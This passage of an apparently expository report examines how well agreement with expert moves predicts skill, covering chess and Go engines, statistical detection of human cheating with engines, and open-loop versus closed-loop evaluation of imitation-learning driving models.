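The order of the three Maia networks depends on whose moves they are matched against. When the reference players are rated over 2000, Maia 1900 leads and Maia 1100 is last, which is presumably also their order of strength. When the reference players are rated up to 1600, the order reverses. Stockfish and Leela would easily beat any Maia network, but Stockfish has the lowest score in every column. Leela is next to last for the two weaker groups and ahead of only Maia 1100 and Stockfish for the strongest group.

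The reference also matters when a network chooses its moves. Maddison and colleagues could set the rank of player that their Go network imitated. Against a fixed opponent, it won 49 per cent of games when imitating a 1-dan player and 68 per cent when imitating a 9-dan player.

Agreement with human moves does not reliably track strength, even among versions of one engine. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish matched more human moves when it looked one move ahead (counting each player's move separately) than when it looked five ahead. Versions that looked 11 to 15 moves ahead agreed with humans almost equally often but clearly differed in strength. The evidence for Leela conflicts. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, a weak version rated 1600 on Leela's internal scale never matched more than 31.4 per cent of human moves, and agreement rose steadily with strength. Tang and colleagues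 report 44.5 per cent for a version labelled 1500 and 44.0 per cent for the strongest version. The labels in the two studies may refer to different networks.

Small differences in agreement can go with large differences in strength, partly because players of very different standards often make the same move. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions. When Tang and colleagues changed the rating Maia-2 was set to imitate and kept the opponent's rating fixed, its move changed in at most 22 per cent of positions. Only a minority of moves separate a beginner from a strong club player, and an agreement score averages them with all the others.

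### Ratings in play and the effect of search

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) had Maia play people on Lichess, each time using the version closest to the opponent's rating. Against players rated around 1100, Maia performed like a player rated 1251. Against players rated around 2500, for whom the closest version is Maia 1900, it performed like a player rated 2138, far below its opponents. In both cases, Maia did better than the players in its training data.

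The team's own program, Allie, learned from 91 million fast games. It takes the players' ratings as an input and is designed to play at its opponent's level. The researchers tested it without search and with two kinds of search, both examining 50 continuations per move on average. Standard search spends the same effort on every move, while adaptive search spends more on moves where Allie predicts a person would think longer. Altogether, the programs played 7,483 games against 2,412 people.

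| Program | Agreement | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, closest version | 51.6% | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, standard search | 55.9% | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 1196 | 2528 |

Allie without search matched human moves four percentage points more often than Maia but did no better against the strongest opponents. Adaptive search raised its performance against those opponents by nearly 400 rating points, while agreement with human moves rose by 0.2 percentage points. Standard and adaptive search have the same agreement score, but their performance against the same opponents differs by 210 rating points.

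Part of the improvement arises because the version without search drew its moves at random from its predicted probabilities, so it sometimes played an unlikely blunder. The agreement score uses only the most likely move. When Allie always played its most likely move and aimed at the level of a 2500-rated player, it performed at 2260 against such players. With adaptive search, it still performed about 270 points better.

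The small gain in agreement came most clearly from games by experts rated 2300 and above, where adaptive search matched more moves than the plain network did. This makes sense because strong players calculate ahead, and a program that never does so will miss moves that they find. But search had lowered Maia's agreement by 5 to 10 points, and it is not clear why it did not lower Allie's. Maia's tests covered players rated 1100 to 1900, who would often overlook what a search finds, but Allie's test games also included many weaker players, and its overall agreement did not fall.

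Programs such as Maia-3 have since raised agreement further. They are better models of how people play, but the results for Maia and Allie give little reason to assume that the newer programs are also better players.

### Outplaying the players in the data

*Transcendence* describes a direct test of a question raised by Maia's ratings, how far an imitator can surpass the players it learns from. The researchers trained three networks, each only on players rated up to a set limit (1000, 1300 or 1500), then rated each network from 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish.

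They varied the *sampling temperature*, which controls how strongly a program favours its most likely move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as its predicted probability, so a move with a probability of 10 per cent appears one time in ten. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. A player rated 450 points above a 1000-rated opponent would win more than nine games in ten.

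The likely cause is the majority vote among players with different weaknesses, and two further findings support this. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but most of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

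The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that this was because its data were less varied. The higher-rated group's choices were indeed less spread out in positions that many players had faced, but these are mostly in the opening and the endgame, and the researchers could not check other positions.

Lowering the temperature should also raise agreement with the training players, so agreement and strength improve together in this case. But an evaluator needs game results to tell when the program has become stronger than the people it copies, because the agreement score doesn't show this.

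### Matching the best move instead

One way to avoid rewarding human mistakes is to score agreement with moves known to be best. Chess puzzles provide such moves, because each has a winning sequence that an engine has checked. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, gave 10,000 Lichess puzzles to a range of programs and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution. Eleven of the programs also played a tournament, with 400 games between each pair.

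Puzzle accuracy put these eleven in nearly the same order as Elo rating. The *rank correlation* between the two, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.95. The lowest-ranked was the network that suggests moves for AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess successor to AlphaGo Zero, playing without search. It solved 56.1 per cent of puzzles and had a rating of 1777. The highest-ranked was Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position, which solved 100 per cent and had a rating of 2935.

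The measure was much less reliable for programs of similar strength that had learned in different ways. The researchers had trained transformer networks with up to 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to estimate Stockfish's score for each move. They compared these with Leela's policy network, the part that suggests moves, playing without search.

| Program | Puzzles solved | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
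| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela's policy network | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 88.9% | 2025 |

The large transformer and Leela's network were equally strong within the margin of error, but the transformer failed fewer than half as many puzzles. The small transformer solved as many puzzles as Leela's network but was 267 rating points weaker. Among the transformers, puzzle accuracy and rating rose together.

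A puzzle has one winning move, and the alternatives usually don't win. Most positions in a game have no such move, and the player has to choose among several sensible ones. A program can be good at one of these tasks and mediocre at the other. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) discusses research on networks of Leela's type, which found that the network often finds the winning move in its middle layers but then chooses a safer one. In the paper's own tests, when a recent Leela network failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71 per cent of the time. Choosing the safer move loses puzzle points, but that move may still be quite good in a game.

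Miłosz and colleagues then tried to make that network stronger without search. Their preferred method trained it on games against itself while keeping it from dropping moves it had originally rated highly. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. Another version, trained only on puzzles, made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost about 260 Elo points, which gives it an expected score of about 18 per cent against the original network.

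This is a clear case of an induced gap, even though the reference moves were correct. Training improved the network's choices in positions with a forced win and evidently damaged its choices elsewhere. Removing errors from the reference does not help if the test covers only part of the task.

Training on the best moves also leaves out how bad the other moves are. In one comparison, Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network to copy Stockfish's choice and another to estimate the chance of winning from each position. In ordinary positions, the copier picked Stockfish's best move 56.7 per cent of the time and the estimator 58.5 per cent, a gap of less than two points. On puzzles, they scored 65.7 and 77.5 per cent, a gap of nearly 12 points.

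Small differences per move can grow in this way because solving a puzzle requires a whole sequence of correct moves. If a program has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each of three moves, it solves 0.9³ ≈ 73 per cent of such puzzles. At 95 per cent per move, it solves 86 per cent. The researchers think the copier may have done worse largely because its training data contained expert choices but no information about the alternatives.

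An Elo rating can also depend on the type of opponent. The largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs there. People may resign lost positions where a program would play on, and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. An evaluator who compares agreement with Elo should take all the ratings from one pool of opponents.

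### When agreement tracks strength

Agreement is most useful for comparing programs that are weaker than the reference players and differ mainly in size or amount of training. A larger network of the same kind tends to get better at most things at once, including matching experts. The networks that played GnuGo are the best example.

A change of method can break the link between agreement and strength at any level of play. The 8-layer Go network was far from professional strength, but its agreement was still misleading because its designers had removed an input that helps to predict human moves. Agreement can also rise with strength among programs that are stronger than the reference players. The larger self-taught Go network matched more professional moves than the smaller one, although both were well beyond human level. Whether agreement tracks strength seems to depend more on shared method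 than on level, but the merged AlphaGo network shows that even a design change within one method can move the two in opposite directions.

When programs are stronger than the reference players, the more common problem is that agreement hardly changes as strength does. Detecting such small changes takes a very large number of positions. Allie's test used 884,049, enough to detect a gain of 0.2 percentage points from adaptive search. With 10,000 positions, the standard error of each score would be about half a percentage point, and an evaluator would probably have concluded that adaptive search made no difference.

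## Judging human players by agreement with an engine

Chess engines now play far better than any person, so evaluators can also score people by how often they choose the engine's move. In the lecture *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, Regan (2024) gave the engine Stockfish 16 a rating of 3544, when only one human player was above 2800. An engine that strong rarely makes mistakes, so a player's move that matches the engine's is rarely a mistake.

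Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses such comparisons to measure skill and to detect players who secretly consult an engine. Game results accumulate slowly. Regan (2015) points out in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection* that 100 rated games in a year is a lot, even for a professional. Moves supply data much faster because each game contains perhaps 25 positions worth judging.

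Agreement still ignores ties and the size of errors, and it also depends heavily on which positions a player happens to face.

### Measures of agreement and loss

Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Week 3*, define several measures, all of which need only an engine's list of moves and their values.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| First-choice agreement | Share of moves that are the engine's first choice |
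| Equal-value agreement | The same, but a move of equal value also counts |
| Top-three agreement | Share of moves among the engine's first three |
| Average centipawn loss | Average gap in value between the engine's best move and the move played |
| Average scaled difference | The same average, with gaps shrunk when one side is ahead |

Suppose an engine values the four best moves in a position at 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and −1.00 pawns. A player who chooses the second move fails on first-choice agreement, passes on equal-value agreement and loses no value. The third and fourth moves both fail on both measures, although the third loses only 5 centipawns and the fourth loses 130. According to ChessBase's *Centipawn Analysis*, someone who always plays a nearly equal second-best move has an agreement score of zero.

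Top-three agreement has the opposite fault of giving credit for bad moves. If only one move saves the queen, a player also gets credit for either of two moves that lose it. Regan therefore has a version that counts a top-three move only if it is at most half a pawn worse than the best move, and he considers this version the best reflection of overall chess skill.

The last two measures are forms of regret, measured in pawns instead of wins. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) compared first-choice agreement and scaled loss with Elo ratings, using games between players of nearly equal rating. These are some of their results for 2006 to 2009.

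| Elo rating | First-choice agreement | Average scaled loss, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Both measures track rating well over thousands of positions. But agreement rises by only 13 percentage points over the 1,100 rating points between a club player and the world elite, or about 1.2 points per 100 Elo. In one game with 25 judged positions, the standard error of an agreement score is about 10 percentage points, equivalent to some 800 Elo. Four games would halve the error, but it would still be too large to tell a master from a good club player.

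The engine in this study was also weaker than today's. Regan and Haworth estimated that it played at a rating of 2650 to 2700 at the search depth they used, and one of its designers put it at about 2750 when searching one step deeper. When players in the 2700 group chose a different move from the engine's, theirs may therefore sometimes have been better.

Average loss also varies a lot from game to game. ChessBase's *Checking games* (2023) gives typical values of 15 to 25 centipawns for strong grandmasters in long games and 30 to 60 for club players, but adds that club players sometimes manage about 10 and that quiet draws tend to produce low values.

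### Why the size of the lead matters

Raw centipawn loss fully penalizes a player for giving up a pawn in a winning position, although this rarely affects the result. It also fully penalizes a losing player for trying a risky move that an engine can refute but a person might not.

Regan and Haworth expected the size of the advantage to affect average loss only once someone was more than a pawn ahead. In data from over 150,000 games, they found that it did so all the way down to zero. They therefore gave each small change in value a weight of 1/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the size of the advantage in pawns, whichever side has it. Adding up these weighted changes gives a logarithm, so a drop from 0 to −1 counts as ln 2 = 0.69, while a drop from +5 to +4 counts as ln 6 − ln 5 = 0.18.

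The scale also narrows the gap between large blunders. From a level position, a five-pawn blunder scores 1.79 and a two-pawn blunder scores 1.10, so the larger one counts as 1.6 times as bad instead of 2.5 times. Regan and Haworth considered this desirable because either blunder may lose the game.

### Easy positions raise anyone's score

Almost anyone will match the engine on an obvious recapture, on opening moves learned by heart and in many simple endings.

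Suppose a player finds the engine's move in 95 per cent of obvious positions and 30 per cent of difficult ones. In a game with 20 obvious positions and 10 difficult ones, the expected agreement is (19 + 3)/30, or 73 per cent. In a game with 10 obvious positions and 20 difficult ones, it is 52 per cent. The player is equally skilled in both games, yet the difference in agreement is larger than that between the 1600 and 2700 groups.

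Leaving out easy positions helps a little. Regan and Haworth skipped the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. But players often prepare well beyond move eight, and no simple rule separates obvious positions from difficult ones.

### Predicting how often a player should agree

Regan's remedy is to work out how many matches an honest player of the same rating would make in the same positions. The calculation has four steps.

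1. An engine values the available moves in each position. Let δᵢ be the scaled loss from playing move *i*, so that δ is 0 for the best move.
2. The player's rating determines two numbers, estimated from many games by players of that rating. Sensitivity, *s*, describes how well the player notices small differences between moves (lower is better). Consistency, *c*, describes how reliably the player avoids bad ones (higher is better).
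3. These give each move a weight *y*ᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/*s*)^*c*). The model then finds the probability *p*₀ of the best move by setting the probability of every move to *p*₀^(1/*y*ᵢ) and requiring them all to add up to 1.
4. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the expected number of matches, *m*. The model also gives a standard deviation, σ, with an adjustment because consecutive moves may belong to one plan. If the player actually made *k* matches, the result is *z* = (*k* − *m*)/σ.

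For example, take a level position with only two legal moves, one of them a pawn worse. With Regan and Haworth's fitted values, a 2700 player finds the better move about 90 per cent of the time and a 1600 player about 79 per cent. If the moves are equally good, both players choose the engine's first choice half the time, so the model doesn't expect anyone to guess how an engine settles ties. (In practice people played the first-listed of two equal moves more often, and Regan and Haworth added a small correction for this.)

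Suppose a player matches the engine on 65 of 100 moves. If the model expected 50 matches with a standard deviation of 5, *z* is 3. If the positions were easier and it expected 60, *z* is about 1. The same raw agreement is unusual in the first case and ordinary in the second.

The predictions were fairly accurate on the games used to fit the model. In the 2006 to 2009 data, predicted agreement was always within 1.5 percentage points of the actual figure. It was too high in 11 of the 12 rating groups, which slightly favours a player under suspicion.

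A wrong rating causes more trouble. If a fast-improving junior is 200 points stronger than their rating, the model predicts about 2.4 too few matches over 100 positions, which adds roughly 0.5 to *z*. Over 900 positions, the shortfall is about 22 matches and the standard deviation about 15, so the same error adds about 1.5. Collecting more games therefore reduces the effect of luck but makes a player with an outdated rating look more like a cheater.

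### How many honest players look suspicious

If the model is right, an honest player has a probability of about 0.00135 of getting a *z* of 3 or more. When an organiser tests many players, a *z* that high is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, because about 13 of every 10,000 honest players will reach it by chance.

The reliability of a flag also depends on how many players cheat. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* estimates that under one per cent of online players do. Suppose we add 100 cheats to the 10,000 honest players, and the test catches half of the cheats. It then flags about 63 players, roughly four in five of whom are cheats. With only 10 cheats, it flags about 18 players, and nearly three-quarters of them are honest.

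Regan (2013), in *Littlewood's Law*, estimates that one widely used weekly collection of over-the-board games contains about 1,000 tournament performances. A *z* of 3.1 should therefore turn up by chance about once a week, and the player is likely to be the one whose good result made people ask for a test. Regan advises ignoring a single result of this size unless something independent, such as physical evidence, points to the same player.

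Regan proposes a threshold of 5 standard deviations for acting on statistics alone. Chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 60 years of those weekly collections. A threshold this high protects honest players but misses many people who cheat only occasionally.

### The "engine correlation" dispute

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis, withdrew from the tournament and hinted that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating in unrated online games as a teenager but denied ever doing so over the board. The world chess federation, FIDE, investigated and found no evidence that Niemann had cheated at that tournament or at other over-the-board events in the preceding three years, according to its *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*.

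Before that finding, many people had relied on engine correlation, a figure produced by the Let's Check tool from the chess software company ChessBase. *The Hans Niemann case* (Carta, 2022) describes how an anonymous Chess.com user ran Niemann's games through the tool and a popular video then presented ten games with a score of 100 per cent as incriminating.

Engine correlation differs from first-choice agreement because it counts a move that matches the first choice of *any* of several engines. A player might match Stockfish on five moves out of ten and at least one of the engines on seven. The score can therefore rise whenever someone analyses the game with another engine, and games that attract attention get more analysis. Scores based on different sets of engines are not comparable. ChessBase's *Let's Check the elite are better than you know* (2022) describes raising the score of a grandmaster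 game played in 2000 above its original 90 per cent by trying engines until one chose a move that the others had not.

Perfect scores were also less rare than the video implied. The same article reports several among roughly 150 games from 1999 and 2000. At the Sinquefield Cup, Niemann had the lowest engine correlation of any player, with 68 per cent in his win against Carlsen. The player with the most games above 90 per cent had a poor tournament. In ChessBase's own tutorial, *Let's Check Engine Correlation*, Albert Silver (2022) warns against reading much into a few isolated high results and gives one of his own games, which scored 86 per cent, as an example of a very good day.

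Carta adds that half of the ten games lasted fewer than 32 moves, which leaves few to judge once the tool has removed known openings. One of Carta's supporting examples is mistaken, though. Carta says another player's perfect game at the Sinquefield Cup had only eight counted moves, but ChessBase had used those numbers to illustrate a game too short to receive a score.

ChessBase warned in its documentation, as quoted by Carta, that "the correlation isn't a sign of computer cheating", because strong players can score highly in tactically simple games. It added that only low values are informative, since they can disprove the illegal use of an engine. This second claim goes too far, because someone who consults an engine once a game, or always picks its second choice, can have a low score. ChessBase was also inconsistent about such figures. Its *Precision count on Playchess*, which covers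 a similar percentage for non-forced moves, invited readers to look for suspicious values.

Regan's method compares how players perform with what their ratings predict. ChessBase reported that it gave no reason for suspicion when applied to two years of Niemann's games, including online ones, and FIDE's investigators reached the same conclusion about his over-the-board play. The method can't rule out rare cheating by any player. *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* reports Regan's rough estimate that a cheat would run a fair risk of detection only by using an engine on about three moves per game over six to nine rounds.

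Similar statistics came up in a later case, FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), which concerned public cheating allegations by the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. According to the complaint, the allegations relied mainly on winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings. Regan and two other experts told the investigators that accuracy metrics and performance ratings are unreliable for proving misconduct. FIDE found Kramnik responsible for false or unjustified public accusations, among other breaches, and dismissed several other charges.

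### Points lost per move in Go

Match rates have the same problem in Go. *AI matching rates*, an online discussion started by Fairbairn, covers lists that rank past masters by agreement with a Go engine, with scores from 46 to 54 per cent. One 3-dan amateur replied that their own rate varied from about 30 to 50 per cent and that professional games ranged from 50 to 80 per cent, so a score of 50 per cent could come from an amateur or a professional. Another player objected that a person may be wise to avoid an engine's top-ranked move if the resulting position takes very deep calculation to defend.

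Modern Go engines estimate the final margin in points as well as the chance of winning. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go*, define the *effect* of a move as the change in this estimated margin. They prefer points to win probability because points make it easier to compare mistakes made at different stages of the game. A one-point mistake might reduce the chance of winning by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end.

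The researchers applied the measure to four online games. In one game, which they judged to be between strong humans, each player lost about 0.65 points per move on average. In another, where they thought both players were probably using an engine, the averages were 0.25 and 0.20. Nobody confirmed who had cheated, so these games illustrate the measure but can't be used to tell how often it is right. The researchers also used their tools in a real tournament and caught a player who admitted cheating, but they doubt that automatic detection will ever be safe, because of false positives.

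Judging moves by their effect on the score is less reliable when a game is nearly decided. A player with a 98 per cent chance of winning may give up points to stay safe, and many engines do the same because they aim only to win, whatever the margin. The lost points then look like poor play, although they barely change the player's chance of winning.

### Estimating rank from a few games

Newer programs learn which features of a player's moves predict rank. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, combined three kinds of evidence: a score from an earlier program trained to tell stronger play from weaker, the size of the player's mistakes as measured by a strong engine, and how probable the player's moves were according to networks, such as Maia, that imitate players at several skill levels. Their program sorted players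 into 11 rank groups in Go or 8 in chess.

| Games available | Correct group, Go | Correct group, chess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 64.8% | 58.7% |
| 10 | 79.6% | 74.3% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 86.2% |

With 20 games, the earlier program alone was right 83.8 per cent of the time in Go and 79.5 per cent in chess. Even with a single game, the new program was within one group of the right answer about 80 per cent of the time.

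Removing the engine-based losses hardly changed the results. With 20 games, accuracy went from 91.7 to 91.9 per cent in Go and from 86.2 to 85.0 per cent in chess. Removing the imitation networks lowered accuracy to 86.4 per cent in Go and 82.2 per cent in chess. The losses may still contain information about skill, most of which the other features already capture.

The imitation networks are useful partly because their predictions differ from strong players' moves. A network that imitates 7-dan Go players may assign similar probabilities to the moves of an 8-dan and a 9-dan player, but one that imitates 1-dan players assigns noticeably lower probabilities to the 9-dan player's moves. A low match rate with weak players can therefore be evidence of strength, provided that the program has learned how match rates relate to rank from players whose rank is known.

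The accuracy figures may overstate how well one person can be judged. Kuboki and colleagues drew each set of test games at random from everyone in a rank group, so 20 games usually came from many different players, whose individual habits would largely average out. If one player with an unusual style played all 20 games, the same habits would recur and would not average out.

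## From single decisions to whole tasks: driving, robots and computer-use agents

An agreement score in chess or Go takes each position from a recorded game, so a program's bad choice in one position doesn't affect the next. Scoring driving the same way misses a large part of the task, because a car that steers slightly wrong for a few seconds can end up somewhere no recorded driver has been and then has to recover.

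An *open-loop test* compares single decisions with a recording, without carrying them out. In a *closed-loop test*, each decision changes the situation for the next one.

Suppose a person drives down the centre of a lane while a camera records ten frames per second. On every frame, a driving model chooses a steering angle that would put the car 2 cm to the left of where the person went. In an open-loop test, the next frame comes from the recording, where the car is back in the centre, so the error is still 2 cm after five seconds. In a closed-loop test, the errors add up, and after five seconds the car is a metre to the left of the centre.

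Another model errs by 2 cm to the left on one frame and 2 cm to the right on the next. It has the same average error in the open-loop test, but its car stays in the lane. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) explain in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that random errors may only cause a slight wobble, while a steady bias in one direction leads to a crash.

The drifting model might still be safe if it steered back as it neared the lane marking. The recording contains no evidence of whether it would, because the person never left the centre. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020) call this the *distribution shift* problem, in which the model's own driving leads to situations missing from the expert's data.

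The recorded path is also only one of several good ones. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a sensible driver turning across oncoming traffic might wait, creep forward or go. Distance from the recorded path doesn't measure how bad a departure is, either. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) give the example of merging left or right on a motorway. Both merges can be equally far from what the driver did, even when one of them would hit a car in the next lane.

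Some tests fall between open and closed loop. A *non-reactive simulation* computes where a planned path would take the car over the next few seconds, while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. It can detect a collision, but the other drivers can't brake or swerve in response to the car.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a system agrees with an expert on 99 per cent of steps, its slips are independent, and any slip makes the whole task fail. The chance of completing 100 steps without a slip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At ten decisions per second, 100 steps is ten seconds of driving. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, the system would need an agreement rate of about 99.9 per cent.

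Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a more general result, that the cost of imitation errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let *T* be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step spent off the road. Let ε be the average share of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert, measured in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. If *J* is the expected total cost, then

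*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε.

The reasoning has three steps.

1. Until its first disagreement, the learner is in situations that the expert would also have reached, so ε applies. The chance of at least one disagreement in *T* steps is at most *T*ε.
2. After that, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε contains no information about what it will do. At worst, every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most *T*.
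3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most *T*ε × *T*, or *T*²ε.

The loss reaches the full *T*²ε only if the disagreements come at the start. If they are spread evenly and the learner never recovers from one, the loss is about half as large for small ε. A learner with 99.9 per cent agreement then loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100, or 18.8 out of 200, where the bounds are 10 and 40. Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the loss. With 99 per cent agreement over 100 steps, the bound is 100, the largest possible loss, so it provides no guarantee.

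This is too pessimistic when the learner can recover. Suppose a car drifts out of its lane on 1 per cent of the steps it spends there, and on each step outside the lane it has an even chance of getting back. It then stays out for two steps on average, and spends about 2 per cent of its time out of the lane, however long the journey. The loss therefore grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound for such cases:

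*J*(learner) ≤ *J*(expert) + *uT*ε′.

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 3, a learner that disagrees with the expert on 1 per cent of 100 steps adds at most 3 to the total cost. On a cliff road *u* can be as large as *T*, in which case the bound is no better than the quadratic one.

The disagreement rate in this bound, ε′, is the rate in the situations that the learner gets into, which an open-loop test does not measure. A wide road with a soft verge makes *u* small because an expert could easily steer back from the verge, but that doesn't help a learner that has never seen the verge and keeps going.

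### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is to collect training data from those situations. Their method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation.

1. The expert performs the task, and a learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the program records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each of those situations.
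4. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new learner, which repeats the process from step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A learner trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps. The laps were nearly all alike, and none included the mistakes the learner made. DAgger added about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its learner never fell off.

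In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in. The DAgger learner also got stuck at first, but this added those positions to its training data, and it learned to get out of them.

DAgger needs an expert who keeps answering questions and a learner that can safely make mistakes. Tampuu and colleagues describe easier alternatives. Developers can mount extra cameras that point left and right, and pair their images with commands to steer back. They can also disturb the expert's steering during recording so the expert has to correct it, although this may be too dangerous on a real road.

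An evaluator could use the same idea to measure ε′ by asking an expert to label the situations that the system under test gets into. But this requires running the system, and the evaluator can then see how well it drove. Every new system would also need new labels.

### Copying the driver's last action

Imitators can fail even on a familiar road if they learn the wrong reason for the expert's actions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the light can learn to brake only when the light is on. It makes few errors on the recording because the light and the brake nearly always go together. On the road, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the model doesn't start braking.

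*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) calls this *causal misidentification*. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains that a hazard causes both the braking and the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common version, which it calls the *copycat problem*, where the misleading cue is the driver's previous action.

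Copying the previous action can produce a very high agreement score. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 steps each. A model that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when braking starts or stops, which happens 20 times, so it agrees with the driver on 98 per cent of steps. But when the model drives, it repeats its own last action, and because it starts without braking, it never brakes.

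Receiving the previous moves as input also raised the Go networks' agreement, but the effect on their play was uncertain, whereas in driving the effect is disastrous. An evaluator can check for this problem by scoring only the steps on which the driver's action changed. In this example there are 20 such steps, and the copying model gets them all wrong.

Results from real recordings suggest that such breakdowns are worthwhile. Codevilla and colleagues scored three existing models on how well they predicted, from dashboard videos, whether the driver would accelerate, brake or turn left or right. The best and worst models were 5 percentage points apart overall (83.3 and 78.0 per cent), but 18 points apart in turns (50.7 and 32.4 per cent). These models never drove, so the larger gap doesn't prove that accuracy in turns predicts driving ability better than overall accuracy does.

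*iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AD-MLP, a driving model with no perception of its surroundings, performed exceptionally well on nuScenes, a popular set of driving recordings. About three-quarters of the scenes in nuScenes involve simple straight driving. In a closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes, AD-MLP completed none successfully.

### Steering error and success in simulation

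Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, varying the training data, the network and the training method. A separate program controlled the accelerator and brake. Each evaluation included 25 journeys to a destination. The researchers compared the share of journeys completed against several measures of steering error on recorded drives.

They report ordinary correlations, which measure how closely the points on a plot follow a straight line. A good error measure should have a strong negative correlation with success, so the list gives the size of each correlation without its sign.

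| Measure of steering error | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, front camera, with disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Share of errors that are large relative to the steering angle | 0.64 |

Changing the test data helped more than changing the formula. The side cameras and the disturbances both add views from off the expert's path, so these tests include some of the situations a drifting car must recover from.

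These figures exclude the 50 per cent of models with the worst error. Narrowing the range this way usually weakens a correlation, so steering error may be more useful for rejecting very poor models than for choosing among good ones.

Two models had similar steering error, but one crashed on every journey and the other completed most of them. The crashing model drove straight well enough but turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large error in a turn lasts only a moment, so it hardly affects the average error.

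The researchers also checked whether each measure would pick the best driver when a developer varied one setting, such as the amount of training data. Squared error picked the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, and the measure based on relative errors did so in 10. Some of these comparisons were very close. With 25 journeys, a difference of 4 percentage points in success rate is a single journey.

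Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with 82 variants of a newer system, on 36 routes that averaged 1.5 km. They used a broader *driving score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other offences. The two measures that had correlations of 0.65 and 0.64 in the earlier study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A measure validated on simple town journeys may therefore be much less reliable in heavier traffic.

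Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors on frames where the model is uncertain, reached a correlation of 0.69. They estimate the uncertainty by running the model several times on the same frame, with random parts of the network switched off, and seeing how much its answers vary. Using several separately trained networks instead raised the correlation to 0.80. The researchers also optimised the method's weights, so the correlation could be lower for systems not used in that optimisation.

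### Distance from the path, or safety and progress

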